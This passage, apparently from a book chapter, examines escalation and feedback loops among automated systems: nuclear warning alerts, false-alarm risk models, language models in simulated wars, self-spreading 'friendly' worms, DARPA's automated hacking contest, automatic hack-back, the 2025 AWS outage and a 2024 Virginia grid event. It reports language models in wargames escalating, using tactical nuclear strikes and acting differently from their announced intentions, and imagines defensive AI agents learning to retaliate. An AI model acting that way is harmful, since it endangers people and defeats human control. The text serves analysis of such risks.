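In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that two opposing sides' warning systems could start reacting to each other in a crisis. One side might see something ambiguous and, as a precaution, disperse its bombers and send submarines to sea. The other side's sensors and listening posts would soon detect these movements but could not show whether they were defensive, because a country about to attack would make the same movements. The second side would therefore take precautions too, which the first would see as evidence that its original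 fear was right. Bracken compared the danger with the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's preparations gave its neighbours a reason to hurry their own.

A false alarm could start such a loop because it prompts real precautions. On 3 June 1980, American bombers had their engines running in response to a false warning of a missile attack on the United States.

The loop gain has the same form as for the two booksellers. If one side raises its readiness by *a* steps for every step it sees the other take, and the other responds with *b* steps, the gain is *a* × *b*. In quiet times each side ignores most of what the other does. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the gain is 0.25 and an alert soon dies away. In a crisis both numbers rise, and if each reaches 1.2, the gain is 1.44 and the alert grows. Nobody has measured these numbers, but the example shows why years of harmless false alarms in peacetime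 are weak evidence of how the next one would develop in a crisis.

In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert could cause a "chain reaction" if Soviet officers saw it on their own warning systems. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". But he wrote after American newspapers had reported the alarm, and the National Security Archive finds it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed it at the time.

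The best-documented case of one side reacting to the other's actions came in November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces in East Germany armed some of their fighter-bombers with nuclear weapons and kept them ready around the clock, according to American intelligence records described by Jones and Hoffman in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert but recommended that American forces not respond with one of their own, and the escalation stopped there.

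Able Archer shows that one side's activity can raise the other's readiness. No known case shows two sides' alerts raising each other through several rounds, so this loop is supported more by argument than by observation. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the loop is unlikely, since few crises have been serious enough to test it.

Later Soviet engineering would have left less room for judgment like Perroots's. During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. If Perimeter lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the remaining missiles. The crew would still have had to decide whether to launch, but in isolation and with little information beyond the system's own sensor readings.

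### Reliable organisations or good luck

Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring on the whole, because the system had caught its own errors before they spread dangerously. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a similar view of other hazardous work. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, and found very few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, trained staff with the authority to act, and constant learning from mistakes. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory, and it conflicts with Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

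The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 book based on declassified records of American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, since these forces had strict discipline, large budgets and a strong incentive to avoid accidents. Either theory could explain why there had been no accidental war, so Sagan looked for near misses and found many that had never become public.

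Several false alarms occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically rang alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error caused the alarm to sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

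Three days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. NORAD could only wait to see whether there was an explosion, and there was none. Seventeen years later, simulated data again appeared on NORAD's screens as an attack, which suggests that the organisation had learned less than high-reliability theory would predict.

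Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. In the 1960s SAC kept a nuclear-armed bomber near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, the result would have looked very much like an attack.

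La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had argued against a simplified version of the Berkeley work. He said that he and his colleagues had described how some unusual organisations operated, and had never claimed that anyone could make accidents impossible. This is fair, but it means the theory offers less reassurance about nuclear weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic. The Berkeley examples are also easier to slow down than a warning system, which has to work within a missile's flight time. Air traffic controllers, for instance, can keep aircraft further apart.

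The alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly support both sides. The direct sensor feeds were the kind of backup that the Berkeley group recommends, and they exposed the false data within minutes. But the 1980 alarm reached the command posts through the line-check message, which was itself a safety measure. The National Security Archive also reports Sagan's objection that officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse.

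### Estimating the risk

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler tried to quantify this danger in a 2013 article in the journal *Science & Global Security*. They considered only wars that start when American or Russian leaders launch missiles because they believe a false alarm. Their model assigns a rate or a probability to each step: how often alarms occur, how often an alarm passes the early checks, and how likely leaders are to launch when it reaches them.

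In simplified form, if serious alarms occur λ times a year and each has a probability *p* of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch in a year is

1 − e^(−λ*p*)

The four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater reported over 18 months give a rate, λ, of about 2.7 a year. If the probability that one leads to a launch, *p*, is one in a thousand, the annual risk of launch is about 0.27 per cent; if *p* is one in a hundred, the risk is about 2.6 per cent. The record is hardly enough to distinguish between these values, because four alarms without a launch would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any *p* up to about 53 per cent.

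Barrett and colleagues had more data but faced the same problem. They used American false-alarm figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s and, because Russia publishes no equivalent, assumed that Russian alarms were about as frequent. They based the likelihood of a launch largely on judgement. Their central estimate was close to 1 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from roughly 0.02 to 7 per cent. The estimates fell when they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

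A range this wide is of little use as a forecast, but it shows which assumptions matter most, and so where better information or a change of policy would help most. The model assumes that leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, but it leaves out the way alerts can provoke one another. If Bracken was right about that loop, the risk would be even more concentrated in a few crises than the model implies.

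### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have been able to study two-sided escalation between automated systems directly, but only in games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), eight copies of a language model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. On each turn the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the game with five different models and three opening situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

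All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races and in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training. In each run, one model played all eight countries, so they all shared any aggressive tendency it had. The setup therefore tested correlated behaviour more than competition between different systems.

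Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and pitted different ones against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. The models first announced what they intended and then chose an action, which could be quite different. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that they also remembered earlier turns, especially those in which the opponent had surprised them.

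At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever surrendered. Full-scale strategic strikes occurred three times, always in games with a deadline, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2's two resulted from the "fog of war", a feature of the game that sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one.

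Jacobs writes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that unintended escalation occurred in 86 per cent of the games, a widely reported figure, and treats it as a mistake by the models. At least part of it came from the rules of the game. The models did control how they reacted to an opponent's escalation, intended or not, and that result is more worrying. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other stepped back only 18 per cent of the time. The remaining cases are not divided into those where the opponent escalated in return and those where it merely held its position, so the figure is not enough to calculate the gain of the loop.

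League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of escalation by AI players is still unknown. They ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The cause could be the model, the scenario or the range of actions available. A game that offers many levels of nuclear action may encourage players to escalate. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, and people might also be reckless when they know that no one will die.

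Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, raises another problem with games in which a language model also decides what happens next. If the model describes the consequences dramatically, its description can drive escalation that researchers then attribute to the players. Matlin would use such games to expose faults in AI advisers, but never as evidence that an adviser is safe. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model could capture how strange people are, even if it imitated human decisions well. Her objection applies to using models in place of human players, and is weaker when researchers are studying how the models themselves would behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends model testing from escalation to proliferation and arms control.

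No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, and several have promised not to automate the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that people would remain in control of that decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia has made no comparable joint statement with the United States. These political commitments include no means of verification and apply mainly to the final decision. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, expects military planners to be more tempted to rely on AI when time is extremely short. A president could then keep full authority over a launch while depending on software to determine whether an attack was under way.

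## Automated responses in cyber defence

Owners of computer networks receive far more warnings than a missile-warning centre does, and they often let software respond without human approval. Automated cyber defences detect signs of an attack, such as known malicious code or an unusual burst of traffic. They can then block the traffic, isolate a computer by cutting its connections, or patch a program by replacing faulty code. A mistaken block can turn customers away, isolation stops whatever the computer was doing, and a bad patch can break a working program.

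One reason for automating responses in cyber defence is that attacks can spread faster than people can decide what to do. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, testimony to Congress for GAO, describes Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next over a network). In January 2003, Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

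The number of alarms is another reason to automate responses. Suppose a company's sensors examine ten million events a day and wrongly flag one in ten thousand, producing 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. A company with fewer analysts has to ignore some of the alarms or let software act on them.

### Blaster and Welchia

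On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows and published a patch for it. Blaster, a worm that exploited the flaw, appeared on 11 August. It infected more than 120,000 computers in the first 36 hours, according to Dacey, and *Communications of the ACM* later reported one security company's count of 1.4 million for all versions of the worm. Blaster made computers crash and restart. *Computer Infection Snarls Global Networks* (Jesdanun, 2003) reports that it closed Maryland's motor vehicle agency for a day.

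A week later, on 18 August, a worm called Welchia began to spread through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster from the computers it entered, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Welchia disrupted networks more than Blaster had, though some people called it a friendly worm.

The trouble came from how Welchia searched for targets. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don’t work*, explain that Blaster searched slowly, using ordinary connections. Welchia first sent out pings, short messages that check whether a computer is reachable, so fast that they clogged the local network. Each computer that Welchia cleaned and patched also became a new source of pings. If each copy sent 300 pings a second, one infected computer would hardly be noticeable, but 5,000 in one organisation would send 1.5 million a second over shared links. Patching some computers did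 not solve this, because they still had to use the same crowded network.

The US Navy and Marine Corps had the best-documented outage. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services nearly stopped on 50,000 of their computers. The network had about 97,000 users at the time. Some early reports said the Navy had taken the network offline, but IT World Canada published a Navy statement that denied this and said the worm had reached only the unclassified part.

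Several other organisations had trouble in the same week. The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but its network could not carry Welchia's traffic, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* describes long queues at Vancouver airport, where Air Canada had to check passengers in by hand, and slow computers in the Kentucky offices that handled food stamps and child support. Welchia was supposed to repair infected machines, but a Symantec executive told Naraine (2003), in *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, that it was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

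In September a defensive measure itself caused an outage. From noon until nine in the evening, the State Department could not check visa applicants against its database of criminal and terrorist records, and it could not issue visas without those checks. The department denied the report in CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* that a virus had crippled the database. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman said that Welchia had never infected the database and that, as a precaution, the department had cut off the network the database used.

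Welchia is an awkward example of an unintended interaction. Its pings would have jammed networks even if Blaster had never existed, so the harm came from thousands of copies of one program sharing the same links rather than from Welchia's interaction with Blaster. It may not have been a defence either. Weaver and Ellis note that Welchia left a back door on the computers it entered, and that criminals often patch a machine they have taken over to keep rivals out. Nobody has established its author's motive, but whether the aim was to defend computers or to control them, the author would have had little reason to jam the networks the worm needed to spread.

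A better-written counter-worm would still have saved few computers if it had started later than the original worm and spread no faster. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers, with each copy trying 200 random internet addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so the number of infected computers doubles roughly every 50 seconds in the early stages. They released an equally fast counter-worm once the first worm had infected 30 computers, which took about four minutes. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3 per cent of the computers. Two worms that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio between them, so a lead of 30 to 1 at the start is still close to 30 to 1 when there are no computers left to infect. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as the malicious worm would save only half.

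### The cost of waiting

Welchia shows what can go wrong with automatic repair, but slow repair contributed as much to the outages. The Navy had had Microsoft's patch for a month but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. It planned to install the patch the same week that Welchia struck. A Navy captain told Route Fifty about this caution, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." The Department of Veterans Affairs had ordered its staff to install the patch in mid-July, but many computers still lacked it a month later. Even the tax authority, which had automated tools for installing the patch, did not finish in time.

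The usual remedy is patch management, in which each computer runs a small program that accepts updates from its owner's central server. Weaver and Ellis prefer this to counter-worms because it reaches only the machines that the owner has enrolled, and because it can be faster than any worm, since it does not have to search for its targets. Veterans Affairs installed automatic patching for its 300,000 computers after the two worms had disrupted its network for two days, according to Nextgov's *Plugging security holes* (2004).

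Central updating can spread one mistake to every computer at once, which the Navy's testing was meant to prevent. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for most of them. This was a fault in one company's product, so it resembles the penny prices of 2014 more than the booksellers' price spiral. A common compromise is to update a small group of computers first and the rest a few hours later. That delay would have made almost no difference against an attack like Blaster, which came 26 days after the patch, but it could leave computers exposed to a worm that exploits a flaw on the day it becomes known.

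### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The best controlled evidence on the drawbacks of automatic patching comes from a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On 4 August 2016, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas for nearly $4 million in prizes, with no human help allowed. They all ran their own copies of the same programs, which contained flaws the organisers had planted. Over 96 rounds, each system could replace a program with a patched version and attack its rivals' copies.

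Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a system earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. It fell if a patched program failed tests of its normal functions or needed over 5 per cent more time or memory than the original. The security score was 2, or 1 if any rival broke in. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system successfully attacked. Replacing a program also took it offline for a round, during which it earned no points and the other teams could inspect the patch.

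Losing that round meant that patching could lower a system's score. A program stayed in the contest for about 17 rounds on average. Leaving aside points for attacking others, a system that left a program unpatched and suffered no break-ins earned 3,400 points (17 × 200). With a perfect patch at the start, it earned 3,200 (16 × 200). If rivals broke into the unpatched program in a fraction *q* of the rounds, leaving it alone earned 3,400 − 1,700*q*, so the perfect patch was better only when *q* was above about 12 per cent. If the patch lowered availability to 0.95, the threshold rose to 21 per cent.

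The actual rate was between those two thresholds. In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzzyll (2016) analysed DARPA's published score data. The totals imply that at least one attack succeeded in 259 of the 1,422 cases in which a program was in play for a round, or about 18 per cent. Patching everything in advance was therefore worthwhile only if the patches were nearly perfect.

Patching only after a break-in would have scored better still, because the successful attacks affected only 20 of the 82 programs. Compared with patching everything at the start, a system that noticed each break-in immediately and then patched would have lost an extra 100 points on each of those 20 programs, or 2,000 in all, but saved 200 on each of the other 62, or 12,400. Price and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Outside a contest, waiting to patch would often be bad advice, because an attacker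 who gets in once can keep any data he has copied.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the Cyber Grand Challenge. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by the company's chief executive, describes how Mayhem decided whether to use a patch. It prepared several patches for each program and replayed tests on them to measure any loss of speed or function. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5 per cent, Mayhem might keep the flawed original running, unless it had evidence of an attack.

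Mayhem also won despite doing nothing for much of the contest, because a fault delivered its data too late to act on for roughly the last 30 rounds. From round 71 to round 94, its score exactly matched the one fuzzyll calculated for an imaginary system that never patched or attacked. Mayhem still finished 8,000 points ahead of the runner-up. Over the whole contest, the imaginary system would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

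That result assumes that attacks which failed against patched programs would also have failed against a system that never patched, and fuzzyll acknowledges that some might have worked. About 41 more successful rounds of attack would have pushed the imaginary system down to fourth place, still ahead of four of the seven real ones. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's similar calculation and considers two explanations. Automatic patching may have damaged availability so much that it was not yet worth using, or the scoring may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Both probably contributed. In the qualifying round, where the organisers attacked every program through the flaws they had planted, a system that did nothing would have scored zero.

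At least two teams badly slowed their own services by installing faulty patches, and in one case this led to a second error. All of a team's programs shared one computer, so a program that used too much processing time slowed the others. One system detected that some of its patched programs were responding poorly, classified their patches as bad, and restored the flawed originals. Those patches were fine, and the fault was in an unrelated program on the same computer. Monitoring software that automatically reverses a company's updates could make the same mistake.

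One team also deliberately misled rival systems by putting a decoy flaw into most of its patches. The decoy looked easy to exploit under analysis, but the contest's hardware never ran that part of the code, so several rivals wasted attacks on it. Price and colleagues found no case in which a patch accidentally created a flaw that a rival then exploited.

### Defenders built on language models

Mayhem then competed against human teams in a tournament and finished last of fifteen, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days. Automated defenders have improved greatly since then. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of its results, describes autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software, rather than in small programs written for the contest. DARPA reported that in the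 final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The systems did not attack one another, so the contest is better evidence of their skill than of how they would interact.

Similar tools are already used on everyday software. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had helped to identify a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers knew about and were preparing to exploit. That October the company said that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had checked every fix before submitting it. Both claims come from the developer and concern repairs to code, which can usually wait for a reviewer.

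A defender that responds to an attack in progress has less time for review. Commercial security products already disable accounts and isolate computers automatically, but few public figures show how often they do so by mistake. Evidence is even harder to find on what happens when several AI defenders respond to the same attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the dangers it surveys as "not yet widely observed in practice". One of those dangers, a coordinated attack by many agents, has since occurred in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Attacks of this kind will give defenders a stronger reason to automate.

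### Automatic retaliation

Except for Welchia and the attacks that the contest's rules allowed, everything described so far happens on the defender's own machines. A more aggressive defence would trace an attack to its source and strike back. In an interview with James Bamford, published in *Wired* in August 2014, Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency was developing such a system, called MonsterMind. By his account, it would watch internet traffic for the patterns of a foreign attack, block the attack, and be able to strike back without a human decision. The NSA has not confirmed this, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the system.

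Snowden's main objection holds whether or not MonsterMind existed. Attackers usually work through machines they have taken over, often in other countries, and in some kinds of traffic they can write a false return address. An automatic counterstrike could therefore hit a hospital whose computer the attacker had taken over. An attacker who knew about the system could also deliberately provoke a counterstrike against another country by making an attack appear to come from there.

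Forged addresses were already causing problems in the month of Blaster and Welchia. *Increase in ICMP scans*, an early SANS Internet Storm Center analysis of the traffic that sensors linked to Welchia, found that some of it carried false source addresses. Sobig, an email worm that spread in the same week, put a stolen address in the sender line of each message. According to Communications of the ACM, the next victims then sent angry emails to the owners of those addresses. They retaliated against the wrong party, on a small scale, and had more time to consider their response than an automated system would allow.

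Two automated systems that retaliate could also provoke each other. Paul Scharre's warning about a "flash war" covers weapons of all kinds, but an essay in Defense One treated computer networks as the most acute case. In its imagined example, one country breaks into another's network to steal information. The second country's defences trace the intrusion and attack the first country's systems, whose defences respond. Rising traffic then crosses preset limits that allow each side to strike more networks. The essay adds that hacking back was not American policy at the time and was not expected to become so, which conflicts with Snowden's claim about what the NSA was building.

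Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, have since described a version with AI agents, which would not have to be programmed to retaliate. An agent protecting a network might learn that attacking the intruder worked better than blocking it, while the intruder's agent might learn that bolder attacks got further.

There is no publicly known case of two countries' automated systems attacking each other in this way. The loop is as hypothetical as the one between two sides' nuclear alerts, and harder to sustain, because a counterstrike works only if the defender can get into the other side's computers. A missile crew needs no such access to raise its readiness. In 2016 the best automated attackers broke into fewer than a quarter of the programs they were given, all of which had planted flaws. If most counterstrikes fail, the loop gain is low and the exchange dies out. The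 difficulty of breaking in was a good reason to doubt a cyber flash war when Scharre and Defense One described it in 2015, but it becomes a weaker reason as AI systems get better at finding flaws.

The Cyber Grand Challenge is also a poor guide to whether such systems would hold back. Teams lost nothing by attacking, so some teams' systems attacked whenever they could, even with methods that had almost no chance of working. The number of attacks stayed limited because the rules allowed only ten attempts per round against each rival's program. No authority could impose such a limit on two governments the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

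A country that stops hacking back can still block traffic, isolate computers and patch, and these measures provide most of its protection. Defense One is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that human operators who noticed the escalation would struggle to end it because whichever country stopped first would be exposed. Sometimes these measures are not enough. For example, a flood of traffic can be so large that blocking it at the network's edge comes too late, and the quickest remedy may then be to disable the machines sending it. Those machines usually belong to other victims, so human checks on the target matter most in these cases.

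## Automated controllers in a cloud outage and a power grid

Cloud companies and electricity networks rely on automatic controllers because machines fail too often for staff to approve every adjustment, and a short circuit on a power line needs a response within a fraction of a second. Two recent failures began with such controllers doing routine work. In October 2025, programs that all belonged to Amazon's cloud business acted in the wrong order. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia with several owners reacted in the same way to a fault on a utility's power line.

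### The empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing over the internet. Its most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025), is Northern Virginia, where many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, new connections to DynamoDB in that region began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a DNS record.

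To reach a service, a program looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives a record listing the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. If the record is empty, the program has no address to send its request to, even if all those machines are running.

AWS kept hundreds of thousands of these records for DynamoDB and split the work of updating them between two programs. The Planner monitored the load balancers, machines that share out incoming requests among servers. It regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers for each DynamoDB address and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor then copied the plan into the DNS records. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one failed.

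Before an Enactor started applying a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It also replaced each record in a single step, so two Enactors working at once could not leave a mixture of two plans. When it finished, it deleted plans much older than its own.

These rules failed because of a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which processes happen to act. The sequence was as follows, with invented letters for the Enactors and invented numbers for the plans:

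1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan applied, and starts work. Unusual delays force it to retry several records.
2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans, up to plan 150.
3. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every record, including the main one for the region.
4. B begins to delete old plans. At the same time, A finally reaches the main record and replaces plan 150 with plan 100.
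5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now the active plan, so every address disappears from the main record.
6. The missing plan leaves the system in an inconsistent state, and none of the Enactors can apply a later plan. Engineers have to repair the record by hand.

A's check was correct when A made it, but it was out of date by the time A wrote to the main record. A second check as part of each write would have stopped A from applying the old plan. The clean-up could also have checked that no record was still using a plan before deleting it. Without the clean-up, the old plan would probably have done little harm, because many of its load balancers would still have been working and a newer plan would soon have replaced it.

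The case has more in common with the honking Waymos than with a simple bug like Knight Capital's, although AWS calls the race condition a latent defect. An Enactor tested on its own would have passed, because no other Enactor could have overtaken it. A careful reader of the code might have noticed the gap between the check and the write, but would have had to think about what a second Enactor could do in the meantime.

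The AWS outage also supports Sagan's argument that backups can create new dangers. AWS ran three Enactors for safety, but the race condition could not have occurred with only one. The spare Enactors could not repair the damage because all three depended on the same broken state.

### A recovery that overloaded other services

Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., as their computers discarded saved copies of the faulty record. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about four-fifths of it came after the original fault was over.

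The next problem was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program that manages the physical machines holds a lease on each one, which it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. AWS does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but customers who tried to start new ones received messages about insufficient capacity.

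When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the expired leases, but there were so many that its requests timed out before they could finish. Each failure added another request to the queue. AWS says the manager had entered "congestive collapse" and could make no progress.

For example, suppose a manager can handle 100 requests a second, and each request expires after five minutes. If 60,000 machines request a lease at once, the manager grants 30,000 leases in the first five minutes, and the other 30,000 requests expire. Those machines send new requests, which join the queue behind the expired ones. If the manager processes the expired requests first, the new ones expire too, because clearing the backlog takes another five minutes. The manager is then working at full speed without granting any leases. If somebody empties the queue, the manager can serve the remaining 30,000 machines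 in five minutes.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the manager's computers, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

The backlog then passed to another program, which sends each new virtual server its network settings. That program fell behind from 6:21, so new servers started but could not communicate properly. Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that distributes customers' traffic, uses automatic health checks to remove faulty equipment. The checks began to fail for healthy equipment because new servers had gone into use before their settings arrived. The load balancers removed the equipment, returned it when it passed the next check, and then removed it again.

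This switching overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service, leaving some customers with too little to handle their traffic. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. Like the trading firms' pauses in 2010, these removals made sense for one suspect machine but did harm when many happened together.

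AWS gives the following times for some of the services affected:

| Service | Disruption, Pacific time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | New connections failed |
| EC2 (virtual servers) | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | New servers failed to start or had network problems |
| Network Load Balancer | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some customers' connections failed |
| Lambda (runs customers' code on demand) | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. | Errors and delays |
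| Connect (call centres) | 11:56 p.m. to 1:20 p.m., with a partial recovery | Callers heard busy tones or silence |
| Redshift (data analysis) | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | Queries failed, and some systems stayed unusable long after DynamoDB recovered |

Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's video and music streaming had problems, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

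The website where customers ask AWS for help also failed, although it had switched to another region as planned. The website was designed to cope if its account-checking system gave no answer, but this time the system gave wrong answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

AWS had switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide by the time it published its account. It promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on, and to add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, test the lease manager's recovery, and restrict incoming work based on queue length. The limit on removing capacity may be more valuable than the fix for the race condition, because it works no matter why the checks fail.

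Outsiders cannot check this account against AWS's internal logs, and it does not explain what slowed the first Enactor. It is still fairly credible, since much of it describes the company's own mistakes in detail. InfoQ reported that the outage started a debate about whether customers should spread their systems across several regions. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

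### Six voltage dips in Virginia

The Virginia power failure began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed and caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. No program involved was working from outdated information. The *Incident Review* published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, reconstructs what followed.

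When a power line short-circuits, automatic switches disconnect it. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, disappear within moments, so the switches then reconnect the line, which is called automatic reclosing. If the fault is still there, the voltage in the surrounding area dips again until the switches reopen.

The fault on the Virginia line was permanent, and the line was set for three reclosing attempts at each end. Both ends made the first attempt together and the later ones at different times, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, at 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The utility's equipment detected and cleared every fault correctly.

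Data centres protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply, which switches to a battery at once. Most battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some data centres instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch these back by hand.

Many of the data centres also counted dips. Typically, if three occurred within a minute, the data centre switched to backup power and stayed on it until someone reconnected it to the grid, an approach NERC (2025) called "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. All of the lost demand came from data centres, none of which the utility had disconnected.

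The counting rule suited each data centre. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS but was writing in his own name, says in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that switching to a battery costs nothing, whereas a rack of computers that loses power "costs everything". He argues that no individual setting was wrong. The industry had copied the same designs from site to site, so its equipment disconnected together.

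Neither the reclosing sequence nor the counting rule would have caused the main loss alone; as with the two booksellers, the effect of each side's rule depended on the other's. The counters would have recorded only one dip if the line had reconnected at the first attempt, and no minute would have contained three dips if the utility had left more than a minute between one pair and the next. But a longer wait would also keep lines out of service after the many faults that disappear quickly, and it would not help with a counter that used a different period. Savalia wants utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that data centres can take them into account.

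### Too much power

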